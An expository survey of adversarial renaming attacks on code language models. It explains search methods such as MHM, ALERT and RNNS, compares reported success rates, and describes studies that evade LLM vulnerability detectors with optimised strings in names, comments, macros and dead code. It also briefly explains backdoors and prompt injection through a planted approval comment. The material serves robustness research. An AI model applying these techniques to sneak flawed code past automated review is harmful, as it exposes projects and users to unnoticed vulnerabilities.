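# Adversarial renaming attacks on code language models, and purifying inputs with a language-model judge

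## What does it mean to mislead a code model by renaming?

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code, usually mixed with ordinary text. Programmers use such models to find bugs, describe what a function does, and write or repair code. Source code is full of *identifiers*, the names that a programmer chooses for variables, functions, parameters and classes. Most of these names are arbitrary labels to the computer that runs the program, but a code model's output often depends heavily on them. Renaming identifiers can therefore change the model's output without changing what the program does.

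*Identifier substitution* means consistently renaming one or more identifiers in order to change a model's output. The model under attack is the *victim model*.

### The models and what people use them for

Nearly all code models are Transformers, the network design behind modern chatbots, and they come in three forms. An encoder-only model, such as CodeBERT, processes a whole snippet at once and turns it into vectors of numbers, which a small classifier converts into a label like "vulnerable". A decoder-only model, such as CodeGPT or a current chat model, produces text from left to right, basing each piece on everything before it. An encoder-decoder model, such as PLBART, uses an encoder to process the input and a decoder to produce the output. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these three as the models under attack in its tests of EP-Shield, a defence that rewrites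 suspicious names. The three models date from 2020 and 2021 and are tiny by current standards, but attack research has been slow to replace them. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still attacks CodeBERT and CodeGPT, with CodeT5 as the encoder-decoder.

The common tasks differ in what goes in and what comes out:

| Task | Input | Output |
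|---|---|---|
| Defect or vulnerability detection | one function | a label: flawed or not |
| Clone detection | two snippets | a label: same function or not |
| Summarisation | a snippet | a sentence that describes it |
| Generation and completion | a description or unfinished code | new code |
| Repair | faulty code | corrected code |

Detection tasks are classification tasks, with one right label per input. The others are generation tasks, where many outputs can be acceptable, so a successful attack is harder to define.

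### How a name reaches the model

Before a model can process a program, a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, short strings that each have an entry in the model's vocabulary. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbours that often occur together in a large corpus. Frequent words end up as one token and rarer ones as several. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives the example of `getUserDetails`, which may become `get`, `User` and `Details`. A compiler instead splits code by the programming language's grammar, so `x+1` is always an identifier, an operator and a number, and a name is one unit however long it is.

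So a new name can change the number of tokens as well as their content. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) measured how much the split into tokens matters even when the words stay the same. The study changed the casing of identifiers, or the spacing around operators, and ran nine models on bug fixing, summarisation and translation between programming languages. Writing `triangle_area` in capitals, for instance, turns two tokens into three. Under each of the six casing rules, accuracy averaged over the nine models moved by less than one percentage point, but this average hides answers that flipped in opposite directions. The strongest model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between right and wrong in 6.09% of the cases where a casing or spacing rule had altered its input, and in up to 60% under a single rule.

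An attacker has no interest in the average. An attacker can try many renamings and keep one that flips the answer the wrong way.

### Two channels in one text

*NatGen* (2022), a paper about training models to turn odd-looking code into ordinary code, divides the information in a program into two channels. The *formal channel* has exact meaning and is used by compilers and interpreters. The *natural channel* consists of names and comments, which people use to understand code and explain it to each other. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) had earlier called these the algorithmic and explanatory channels, and *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) called them the human-machine and human-human channels. Programmers keep coining new identifiers, and a programming language accepts almost any string of letters as a name, so an attacker has many ways to change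 the natural channel.

A model learns from names and structure together, because in ordinary code they agree. A function called `sort_list` nearly always sorts a list. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by obscuring the names and leaving the structure alone. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. In one case, GPT-4o had correctly identified a Minesweeper game, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line. Its score dropped only from 73.4 to 70.1 on competitive-programming solutions, where variable names have a median length of about two characters to begin with. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

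Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, accept that a model ought to use names, since good names help human readers too, even though misleading ones mislead them. They criticise how models behave when a name and its implementation disagree. In their tests on older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, outputs often moved towards the meaning of the false name. Names mattered less when a model had to infer a variable's type and could work it out from the nearby code. It seems right to accept the use of names and to call it a failure only when a model gives them so much weight that they override code which plainly does something else.

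### What a renaming attack looks like

Take an invented C function as an illustration. Before renaming:

```c
static size_t copy_request(char *out, const char *user_input) {
    char buffer[16];
    strcpy(buffer, user_input);
    strcpy(out, buffer);
    return strlen(buffer);
}
```

After renaming:

```c
static size_t show_label(char *out, const char *fixed_title) {
    char title[16];
    strcpy(title, fixed_title);
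    strcpy(out, title);
    return strlen(title);
}
```

Both versions have the same flaw. `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits, so any input longer than 15 characters runs past the end of the 16-byte array. Only three names differ. The words `user_input` and `buffer` hint at danger, while `fixed_title` suggests harmless text that the programmer wrote in advance. A detector that leans on such hints could flag the first version and pass the second. (Whether this particular pair would fool any particular model is a separate question.)

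The attacker cannot rename `strcpy` and `strlen`, because they are functions in the C library. The keyword `static` confines the function to its own file, so the attacker only has to rename the calls in that file. Renaming is generally a *semantics-preserving change*, an edit that leaves what the program does unchanged, if it covers a name's definition and every reference to it and does not collide with another name. It can still break a program that looks up a function by a name stored as text, or that writes field names to a file for another program that expects them. Shen and colleagues exclude such cases, leave external names alone, and check that the syntax tree (the compiler's structured representation of a program) is identical apart from the renamed identifiers.

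### The definition

Let f be the victim model, x a program and y the right answer for it. An *adversarial example* is a slightly altered program x_adv for which:

- f(x) = y, so the model was right on the original;
- f(x_adv) ≠ y, so the model is wrong on the altered version;
- E(i | x_adv) = E(i | x) for every legal input i, where E(i | x) is the output of program x when it runs on input i.

The program is the input to the model, and i is the input to the program. The third condition, from the formula in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), requires equal behaviour on every legal i, not just on a few tests. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a specific one, such as "safe".

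Mu and colleagues add a requirement that Pan and colleagues' formula lacks: the altered code should also respect the natural channel, with reasonable names that follow coding conventions. Researchers call this property *naturalness*, meaning how closely code resembles what an experienced programmer would write. Naturalness matters because a human or machine reviewer might notice gibberish names. It isn't necessary for an attack to work, since renaming to gibberish can still flip the victim model's label.

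Equal behaviour is also harder to establish than to define. Duan and colleagues point out that most benchmarks consist of isolated snippets that can't simply be compiled and run. They claim no formal equivalence for their altered programs, and they ran the code only for the executable part of their vulnerability data. This is less of a problem for pure renaming than for rewrites of loops or branches, because checking scopes and references covers most of what could go wrong.

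For generation tasks the condition f(x_adv) ≠ y is too crude, because a summary can differ from the reference and still be correct. Mu and colleagues instead require the probability of the right output to fall significantly. Duan and colleagues use a practical cut-off for summarisation, counting an attack as successful when the BLEU-4 score drops from above zero to zero. BLEU-4 measures the overlap in runs of up to four words between the model's summary and a reference. A good paraphrase can also score zero, so success rates are a looser measure for summarisation than for detection, and the two are not directly comparable.

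### Other changes, and what the attacker knows

Renaming is a *token-level* change. A *statement-level* change adds or removes whole statements, typically by inserting dead code, which never runs or has no effect. A *structure-level* change rewrites the form of the program, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Pan and colleagues list 16 common rewriting rules, and a few of them are less safe than the word "equivalent" suggests: replacing `float` with `double` changes how a program rounds. Next to that, renaming is a clean edit. (Attacks on the written instructions for code generation need different categories, and *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) sorts changes by character, word and sentence.)

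Mu and colleagues attribute the popularity of token-level attacks to their high success rate and low detectability. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that code models are most sensitive to structural changes. Both claims can be true, since the most popular attack need not be the one models are most sensitive to, but code models are clearly vulnerable to more than renaming.

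Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute which change would increase its error most, while a *black-box* attacker lacks them. Some black-box attackers build adversarial examples against their own model and hope that these also fool the victim. Others query the victim repeatedly and observe its answers, which is much easier if it returns a confidence score with each label. Many experiments give the attacker both that score and the correct label. Duan and colleagues say that their set-up is meant to test robustness, not to demonstrate an attack on a real service.

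### Backdoors and prompt injection

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that a model already has after ordinary training, whereas a *backdoor* is a weakness that an attacker plants by adding doctored examples to the training data or tampering with the training itself. The backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Yang and colleagues treat 5% of the training data as the most that an attacker could realistically doctor. The two attacks are easy to confuse because the trigger can be a renamed identifier, which makes the edit to the program look like identifier substitution. But the backdoor works because of what happened during training, so the remedy has to deal with the training data or the trained model.

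*Prompt injection* targets models that follow instructions. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model processes, such as a code comment telling the reviewer to approve the file. Renaming `buffer` to `title` adds no instruction. But a name is also text, so a function called `reviewer_should_approve_this` would be a borderline case.

### Counting successes

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 functions and gets 900 right. Its *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked, is 90%. An attacker now works on those 900 and finds renamings that turn 180 answers wrong. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs the victim model first got right that the attack turns wrong:

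180 / 900 = 20%

The 100 functions that the detector misjudged from the start do not count, because there was nothing left to break. Accuracy under attack uses all 1,000 functions:

(900 − 180) / 1,000 = 72%

Now add a defence, and suppose it brings back the right answer on 153 of the 180 successful adversarial examples. The *defence success rate* is the share of successful adversarial examples on which a defence restores the right output:

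153 / 180 = 85%

Accuracy under attack rises to (720 + 153) / 1,000 = 87.3%, provided the 720 answers that were still correct after the attack stay correct under the defence. Mu and colleagues report both rates without giving formulas, but they kept only successful adversarial examples in their data, which is consistent with this calculation.

A defence can have a high success rate yet rescue few functions. Against a weak attack that flips only 18 of the 900 right answers, the same 85% rescues about 15 functions. The rate also excludes any damage the defence does to unattacked code. If the defence spoils 30 of the 900 right answers without an attack, clean accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, but the defence success rate stays at 85%.

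## How do attackers choose the new names?

An attacker can rename almost anything in a function, but only some renamings change the victim model's answer. To find them, the attacker has to decide which identifiers to rename, which new names to try, and how to use the victim's answers to earlier attempts.

Attackers can try every combination of names only on the smallest functions. Suppose a function has 10 identifiers and the attacker has 30 candidate names for each. Every identifier can keep its name or take one of the 30, which makes 31^10 versions, or about 820 trillion. Choosing names for one identifier at a time takes at most 10 × 30 = 300 queries, but it can miss names that only work in combination. Much of the research on these attacks has been about finding such combinations with a practical number of queries.

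### Following the gradient to a legal name

A white-box attacker can use the victim model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would raise the model's error. Yefet and colleagues applied gradients to renaming in 2020 with an attack called DAMP (discrete adversarial manipulation of programs). Gradients are hard to apply to names because they describe small, continuous changes, and there is no name halfway between `total` and `count`.

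Wen, Hu and colleagues, in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a 2025 comparison of renaming attacks, explain how DAMP gets round this. It represents a name as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every name in the vocabulary, where the current name has the value 1 and all others have 0. Let v be this vector and L the victim's error on the right answer. One step of the search computes

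v′ = v + η ∇L(v)

where ∇L(v) is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. The result is a blend of many names, so DAMP picks the entry with the highest value and uses that name.

To keep the program valid, an attacker can limit new names to those the programming language allows, excluding keywords and names already used in the same scope. If the victim model's tokenizer splits names into pieces, the pieces must together form a legal name. The gradient only estimates the effect of a small change, and a new name is a large change, so the attacker then runs the victim model on the renamed program to measure the actual effect.

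A legal name can still be unrelated to the one it replaces. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, object that DAMP has no way to keep its candidates close to the original name, so it may choose names as irrelevant as random ones.

The same method can, in principle, produce one string that serves many programs. Instead of raising the error on a single program, the attacker looks for the name w that maximises the average error over m programs:

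(1/m) × [L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + Lₘ(w)]

Here Lⱼ(w) is the victim's error on program j after one of its identifiers is renamed to w, and w must be legal in all m programs. The search takes a lot of computation, but the attacker runs it only once and can then put the name into new programs without querying the victim. The name works on new programs only if the victim has learned a link between it and a label that holds across programs. A name chosen for one particular program will usually work at least as well on that program. Using the same name everywhere also makes it easy for a defender to block once they notice it.

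### Random proposals and ranked identifiers

Black-box attackers can't use the victim model's gradients, so they rely on its outputs. MHM (Metropolis-Hastings modifier), also from 2020, proposes random renamings and uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling to decide which to keep. This method always accepts a step that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it. In the simplest textbook version, the probability of accepting a worse step is the new score divided by the old one. If the score is the probability of a wrong label, a renaming that lowers it from 0.30 to 0.24 is kept with probability 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%. Accepting some worse steps helps the search continue when no single renaming would improve the score but a combination would.

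WIR-Random (2022) is simpler. It replaces one identifier at a time with the placeholder `UNK` and measures the change in the victim model's probabilities to estimate how much the model relies on that identifier. It ranks the identifiers by this estimate (WIR stands for word importance rank), then tries random names for each, starting with the most important.

Take the unsafe C function `copy_request` from the previous section, and suppose a detector gives it a 0.90 probability of being flawed. With invented numbers, the ranking step could look like this:

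| Identifier replaced by `UNK` | Probability of "flawed" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| `user_input` | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| `buffer` | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| `copy_request` | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| `out` | 0.88 | 0.02 |

This takes five queries, one for the original and one for each row. The attacker starts with `user_input` and tries 30 random names, the best of which lowers the probability to 0.58. That is still above 0.5, so the label stays "flawed". The attacker keeps this name and moves on to `buffer`, where the twelfth candidate lowers the probability to 0.47 and flips the label. The attack uses 5 + 30 + 12 = 47 queries in total, whereas trying every possible version would take 31^4 = 923,521.

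The ranking mostly saves queries. Wen and colleagues compared a ranking of this kind with a random order, using the same search method and similar candidate names. The average success rate was 46.1% with the ranking and 45.9% with the random order, which needed 17% more queries.

### Candidates that suit the code

Random names make a function look odd to readers. ALERT (2022) therefore gets its candidates from a language model: it hides a variable name, has a version of CodeBERT fill in the blank, and keeps the suggestions most similar to the original name. It then replaces identifiers greedily, taking the best available name at each step. If this fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of complete sets of renamings. The algorithm combines parts of different sets, makes random changes, and keeps the sets that most mislead the victim model.

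*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, which borrows names from programs that the victim model puts in a different class. CODA finds the victim's second most likely label for the program under attack and samples 256 training programs that the victim correctly gives that label. It keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack, ignoring names in the comparison. It then tries names from these 64 programs, starting with those closest in meaning to the originals.

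In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the target is a sorting function and the reference checks for palindromes. After the attack gave the sorting function two parameter names and the `while` loops from the reference, CodeBERT classified it as a palindrome checker with 90.88% confidence.

Borrowing names greatly reduces the search. Over five classification tasks with CodeBERT as the victim, CODA succeeded on 73.04% of the programs on average, compared with 38.48% for ALERT, and needed 78.58% fewer calls to the victim. But CODA also rewrites loops, branches and calculations before renaming anything, so the gains can't be attributed to renaming alone. It also needs labelled programs from the victim's training set, which an outsider might not have.

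Du and colleagues' Beam-Attack takes account of where a name appears. In a preliminary test, they ran MHM on CodeBERT and let it change at most three names, all from one kind of place in the code. For vulnerability detection, the attack worked on 21.07% of programs when it changed names from `if` statements, but only 7.37% when it changed names from `throw` statements. For summarisation, changing up to three names among the function's own name and its parameters worked in 88.81% of cases, and changing just one worked in 61.32%.

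Beam-Attack starts with the most promising kind of statement and uses beam search, which keeps the best two to five versions of the program at each step, depending on the task. A name that looks second best at first can therefore still be chosen later. The candidate names come from CodeBERT, as in ALERT, but Beam-Attack generates new ones whenever the surrounding names change. Over 18 experiments, its success rate averaged about a fifth higher than ALERT's, with 12% fewer queries.

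RNNS, from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, starts from a large pool of real variable names collected from public code. An encoder E turns each name into a vector, so that similar names lie close together. RNNS then uses its past successes to predict where in this space to look next:

Δe = E(current name) − E(previous name)

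s_new = (1 − α) s_old + α Δe

seed = E(current name) + s_new

Here s is a running average of the directions that have worked so far, and α controls how much the latest step counts. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.2. Suppose the previous name lies at (0.20, 0.50), the current one at (0.40, 0.40), and s starts at zero. Then Δe is (0.20, −0.10), s becomes (0.04, −0.02), and the seed is (0.44, 0.38). RNNS picks the 60 names nearest to this point and tests only those on the victim. To keep the new name close to the original, RNNS requires their vectors to be similar and their lengths to differ by fewer than four characters.

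Zhang and colleagues compared RNNS with MHM and ALERT on 18 victim models, and RNNS had the highest success rate on all of them. It also changed fewer variables per successful attack, about 3.6 on average against 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT.

### How often the attacks succeed on older models

Mu and colleagues ran four of these attacks to build the data for EP-Shield. Their attack success rates, in percent, were:

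| Task | Victim model | MHM | WIR-Random | Beam-Attack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 36.59 | 28.70 | 17.52 | 11.07 |
| | CodeGPT | 48.89 | 37.91 | 17.49 | 13.02 |
| | PLBART | 46.11 | 34.67 | 15.47 | 10.45 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 41.94 | 15.01 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| | CodeGPT | 33.90 | 16.52 | 6.15 | 5.05 |
| | PLBART | 31.57 | 21.51 | 12.27 | 15.21 |
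| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 90.55 | 70.54 | 44.69 | 39.43 |
| | CodeGPT | 92.25 | 60.83 | 32.91 | 31.28 |
| | PLBART | 91.80 | 64.86 | 65.34 | 59.43 |

MHM has the highest success rate in every row. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, it succeeds about 25 times as often as ALERT. On summarisation, it exceeds 90% for all three models, although summarisation rates depend on a loose test of success, as the previous section explained. Beam-Attack beats ALERT less consistently here than in Du and colleagues' own experiments. ALERT has the higher rate on vulnerability detection for both CodeBERT and PLBART.

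ALERT's 1.67% success rate depends on the detectors and benchmark used to test it, not just on the attack. Mu and colleagues trained their vulnerability detectors on the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite on which the same kinds of models reach 97% accuracy or more in Du and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues used Devign, a collection of functions from C projects, where CodeBERT was right only 63.76% of the time. There, ALERT succeeded on 52.29% of the functions that CodeBERT had classified correctly. A detector with such low accuracy probably gives many of its right answers with little confidence, and those are easy to overturn. Rates also differ between studies that use the same benchmark. Du and colleagues measured 57.12% for MHM against CodeBERT on OWASP, compared with Mu and colleagues' 41.94%.

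### The trade between success and natural names

Du and colleagues attacked more than 150,000 programs and sent over 100 million queries to CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. Besides MHM, WIR-Random and ALERT, they tested ACCENT, which picks names whose vectors are similar to the original's, and StyleTransfer, a bundle of structural edits such as swapping loop types. Averaged over three models and three tasks:

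| Attack | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 213 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.12% | 446 |

Du and colleagues conclude that more successful attacks generally need more queries. The averages support this only weakly, since ALERT used the most queries but ranked fourth in success. The results better support their other conclusion, that effective attacks tend to produce less natural code. Programs altered by MHM and WIR-Random resembled the originals least, both in their vectors and in the number of characters changed. A language-model judge also rates the names from these two attacks lower than ALERT's. Du and colleagues suggest that strange names work because they take the program outside the range of code that the victim model was trained on.

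These attacks differ in both their candidate names and their search methods, so comparing whole attacks can't show which difference matters. Wen and colleagues separated the two by giving every search method the kind of candidate names ALERT uses. MHM then became the weakest of the guided methods, with an average success rate of 38.0%, while the others reached 45% to 49%. MHM's high success rates elsewhere therefore probably come more from its freedom in choosing names than from its search method.

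Giving an attack more freedom in choosing names doesn't always help it. When Wen and colleagues let MHM use strings of random characters, its success rate rose from 38.92% to 59.91% on sorting programs by the problem they solve, but fell from 14.28% to 3.73% on clone detection. In Mu and colleagues' tests, MHM did far better on clone detection with its own supply of names. One possible reason is that MHM originally draws on a vocabulary of words, whose meanings can mislead the victim model in a way that random characters can't.

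Wen and colleagues also asked three experienced developers to judge the renamed code. The developers flagged random strings as unnatural 97% to 100% of the time, but ALERT-style names only 6% to 10% of the time. They flagged a third set of names, chosen to keep the vector of the whole program similar instead of just the name's, 21% to 35% of the time. With greedy search, attacks using this third set succeeded 50.98% of the time on average, compared with 45.14% for ALERT-style names. Three developers are too few to establish exact rates, but the gap between random strings and the other two sets is large.

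The clearest evidence for the trade-off comes from the RNNS attack, whose success rate rose on all 18 victim models when Zhang and colleagues removed its limits on similarity and length. The gain was small for defect detection with CodeBERT, from 69.18% to 72.29%, but large for identifying a program's author, from 73.39% to 91.74%.

Still, a better attack can succeed more often while changing the names less. In Du and colleagues' study, ACCENT had a higher success rate than MHM against PLBART on clone detection (51.64% to 45.89%), with names closer to the originals and less than a tenth of the queries. RNNS beat MHM in every comparison while making smaller changes. However, Zhang and colleagues measured those changes by the length and number of the new names, and a short, real variable name can still fit the surrounding code poorly.

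### Reusing an attack on another model

Attackers who search for names using their own model need those names to fool the victim model too. Wen and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer among CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT (a relative of CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data through a program) and CodeT5. MHM's adversarial examples transferred best, and 33% of those that fooled one model also fooled another.

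That figure counts only programs on which the first attack succeeded, and MHM succeeded on fewer programs in these experiments. As a share of all programs the models originally classified correctly, every method transferred at a similar rate, around 15%. Wen and colleagues also tested a small sample on GPT-3.5, where a genetic search did best instead of MHM.

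## How often do attacks fool models that look for defects?

Someone attacking a vulnerability detector usually only needs it to pass a flawed function as safe. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) studies this attack on automatic checks that decide whether new code may enter a project without human review. The attacker starts with a flawed function that the detector flags, then edits the surrounding text until the verdict changes.

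### Five places for a string

Sun and colleagues collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 3,000 from the PrimeVul dataset and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. They asked six models to label every function "vulnerable" or "benign" and to name the variable at fault. CodeAstra, with 7 billion parameters, is the only one built specifically to find vulnerabilities. The others are general or coding models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini.

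The attack reuses one string across many programs, as the previous section described. Here a gradient search on ten vulnerable functions looks for a string that pushes the model towards "benign". In the main experiment, the search ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which was not one of the six models under attack. Sun and colleagues searched separately for each of five placements:

- **Renaming:** the string becomes the new name of the variable that the detector blamed, or of the most frequent local variable if it blamed none.
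- **Comment:** the string appears above the function, disguised as a commit hash (an identifier that version-control software gives to a change).
- **Macro:** the string forms part of the name of a macro that the program never uses.
- **`#ifdef` block:** the string sits in a log statement that the compiler skips.
- **Dead code:** the string sits inside an `if (0)` branch, which never runs.

An attack counts as successful only if the model flagged the function before the attack and returns a well-formed "benign" verdict after it. Refusals and garbled answers count as failed attacks.

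Sun and colleagues also introduce *complete resistance*, the share of initially detected vulnerabilities that a model still detects under all five variants. GPT-4o detected vulnerabilities in 2,300 of the 5,000 functions before the attack. It still detected 299 of these under all five variants, so its complete resistance is 299 / 2,300 = 13%.

| Model | Detected before the attack | Complete resistance, transferred strings | Complete resistance, strings optimised on the model itself |
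|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 0.62% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 13.00% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 55.96% | not tested |

Five of the six models have a complete resistance of 13% or less. CodeAstra initially detected 3,454 vulnerabilities, but it continued to detect only four of them under all the strings optimised against it. GPT-5-mini did much better, though its detection rate would fall from 73.62% to 41.20% against an attacker who could use whichever variant worked on each function. An attacker with a single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest, but complete resistance can only fall or stay the same as researchers add more variants.

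### Renaming by itself

Most of this damage doesn't come from renaming. The success rates of the transferred strings, in percent, were:

| Model | Renaming | Dead code | Comment | Macro | `#ifdef` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.66 | 59.79 | 64.50 | 96.33 | 99.03 |
| CodeAstra | 4.72 | 72.12 | 78.60 | 75.48 | 42.59 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.31 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 86.83 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.94 | 63.15 | 91.53 | 85.81 | 98.84 |
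| GPT-4o | 31.09 | 19.09 | 65.48 | 42.35 | 71.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.62 | 17.58 | 18.34 | 21.57 | 28.14 |

Names optimised to fool one model fooled a different model in 1.31% to 34.66% of cases. Random renaming worked in 7% to 30%, so the optimised names seem to lose much of their advantage when transferred.

Renaming is far more effective when the attacker can run the search on the victim model itself. This raised the success rate from 26.94% to 92.60% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 4.72% to 85.41% on CodeAstra, but StarCoder2 remained fairly resistant, at 16.27%. The search on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and found a single name that worked on 1,038 of 1,121 detected functions. These rates depend on which ten functions are used for the search. When Sun and colleagues repeated the search with three different sets, CodeAstra's rate averaged 80.7%,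 with a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

Renaming probably transfers so poorly because an optimised name exploits details of one model, while the other placements exploit a tendency that many models share to give weight to text that never runs. Sun and colleagues also attribute the success of macros and `#ifdef` blocks to this tendency. The search doesn't seem to be the problem. On Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the search for a name improved steadily, while the search for a comment string got stuck early at a much higher error, yet the comment strings transferred better to every other model.

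The wording of the templates around the strings could also contribute. The comment includes the words "status verified", the macro's name begins with `SAFE_FUNC_`, and the skipped log statement calls `benign_log`, whereas renaming adds no such reassuring words. The template can't explain much of the effect for comments, because random tokens in a comment succeeded only 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the optimised string. Sun and colleagues report this control only for comments, so the wording may matter more in the other placements.

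The low success rate of renaming attacks on GPT-5-mini is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues tried a name optimised on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but this raised the rate only from 10.62% to 13.4%. They conclude that the low rate was probably not due to using a smaller model for the search. But CodeAstra also appeared to resist transferred names until the search ran on CodeAstra itself. The results show that GPT-5-mini resists names optimised on other models, but not whether it would resist names optimised on GPT-5-mini itself.

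Renaming is also harder to remove than most other attacks. A defender can strip comments and preprocessor lines before running the detector, but can't strip names because the program needs them.

### Combining new names with new structure

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that alternates between renaming variables and rewriting control structures, such as turning `while (1)` into `for (;;)`. The attack keeps a population of altered programs and moves them towards the best ones found so far. When one kind of edit stops lowering the detector's confidence, it switches to the other and continues from the best program.

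The victim models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Yang and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT, which only renames, and with DIP, which only inserts dead code. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

| Dataset | ALERT (renaming) | DIP (dead code) | HogVul (renaming and structure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 79.6% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| DiverseVul | 50.3% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
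| BigVul | 53.4% | 65.3% | 83.4% |

HogVul succeeded in 75.29% to 97.28% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and had a higher success rate than the two attacks it was compared with in every test. Against the same three models, renaming was more effective than dead code on Devign but less effective on DiverseVul, so it makes little sense to call either edit stronger in general. Some of HogVul's lead may also come from better searching, since it uses a different search method from the other two attacks.

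*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds places in a function where one of 19 rewriting rules applies, then prompts GPT-4o-mini to make the change. The rules cover control statements, nesting, operators, and names and types. After up to four rounds of changes, the attack misled six detectors in 51.18% of cases on average, compared with 11% to 17% for four attacks that mostly rename identifiers. The detectors had between 60 million and 3 billion parameters, and the test used 862 vulnerable functions from BigVul and Devign.

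Jung and colleagues also applied each rule once by itself, which should show how much renaming contributes. On BigVul, changes to control statements flipped about 70% to 80% of the verdicts for five of the six detectors. Replacing names with meaningless ones such as `var1` flipped 51% on average over all six, while reassuring names such as `secure_file` flipped 46%, so names that sound safe apparently give an attacker no advantage over meaningless ones.

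However, these figures probably don't measure the effect of names. Adding redundant brackets to an expression flipped about half of the verdicts for the same five detectors, and so did asking GPT-4o-mini to transform the code without telling it to attack anything. ALERT, which searches for the most harmful names but leaves the rest of the function unchanged, succeeded less than 3% of the time against these five. The most likely explanation is that the detectors react to something that changes whenever GPT-4o-mini rewrites a function, perhaps its spacing or layout. GPT-4o-mini might also repair some of the flaws without being asked.

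GraphCodeBERT shows the opposite pattern on BigVul. AdvCodeGen succeeded against it only 14.37% of the time, while ALERT succeeded 52.07% of the time. Jung and colleagues suggest that GraphCodeBERT's use of data flow protects it from structural changes but makes it easier to fool with new names. But GraphCodeBERT was a much weaker detector on this dataset, finding only about 40% of the vulnerable functions while CodeBERT found about 96%, so its architecture may not be the cause.

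On Devign, single changes did less damage overall, but renaming was more effective relative to other changes. Using names like `var1` flipped 28% of the verdicts on average, while changing control statements flipped about 20%.

The two studies also report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on BigVul is 56.02% in Yang and colleagues' experiments but 2.54% in Jung and colleagues'. On Devign, the rates are 78.35% and 22.22%. Jung and colleagues removed near-duplicate functions from their test set and capped the number of search steps, which could account for part of the gap. A single published success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a different CodeBERT detector would withstand the attack, even on the same dataset.

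### Heavier obfuscation

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests renaming alongside much more drastic forms of obfuscation, which makes code hard to understand without changing what it does. The study covers 19 techniques, 15 language models and 565 vulnerable files in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), C, C++ and Python. GPT-4o produced the obfuscated versions. The study tests ordinary obfuscation rather than an optimised attack, because it doesn't search for the change that hurts a particular model most.

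Li and colleagues also use a stricter test that requires the model to name the correct type of vulnerability, not just give a yes-or-no verdict. An attack succeeds if the model names the type correctly for the original file but not for the obfuscated one.

*Virtualisation* was the most effective technique, with a success rate of about 80% on C and C++. It replaces the program's statements with instructions for a small interpreter and adds that interpreter to the program. Mixing in a second programming language came next, at about 75%.

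Replacing names with meaningless ones had a weak and uneven effect. On the Solidity files, o3-mini's detection rate fell from 89% to 84%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 83% to 77%. On the Python files, GPT-4o's fell from 27% to 20%, but DeepSeek-V3's rose from 24% to 28%. Li and colleagues suggest that renaming sometimes helps because it removes misleading hints and leaves the model with the logic of the code.

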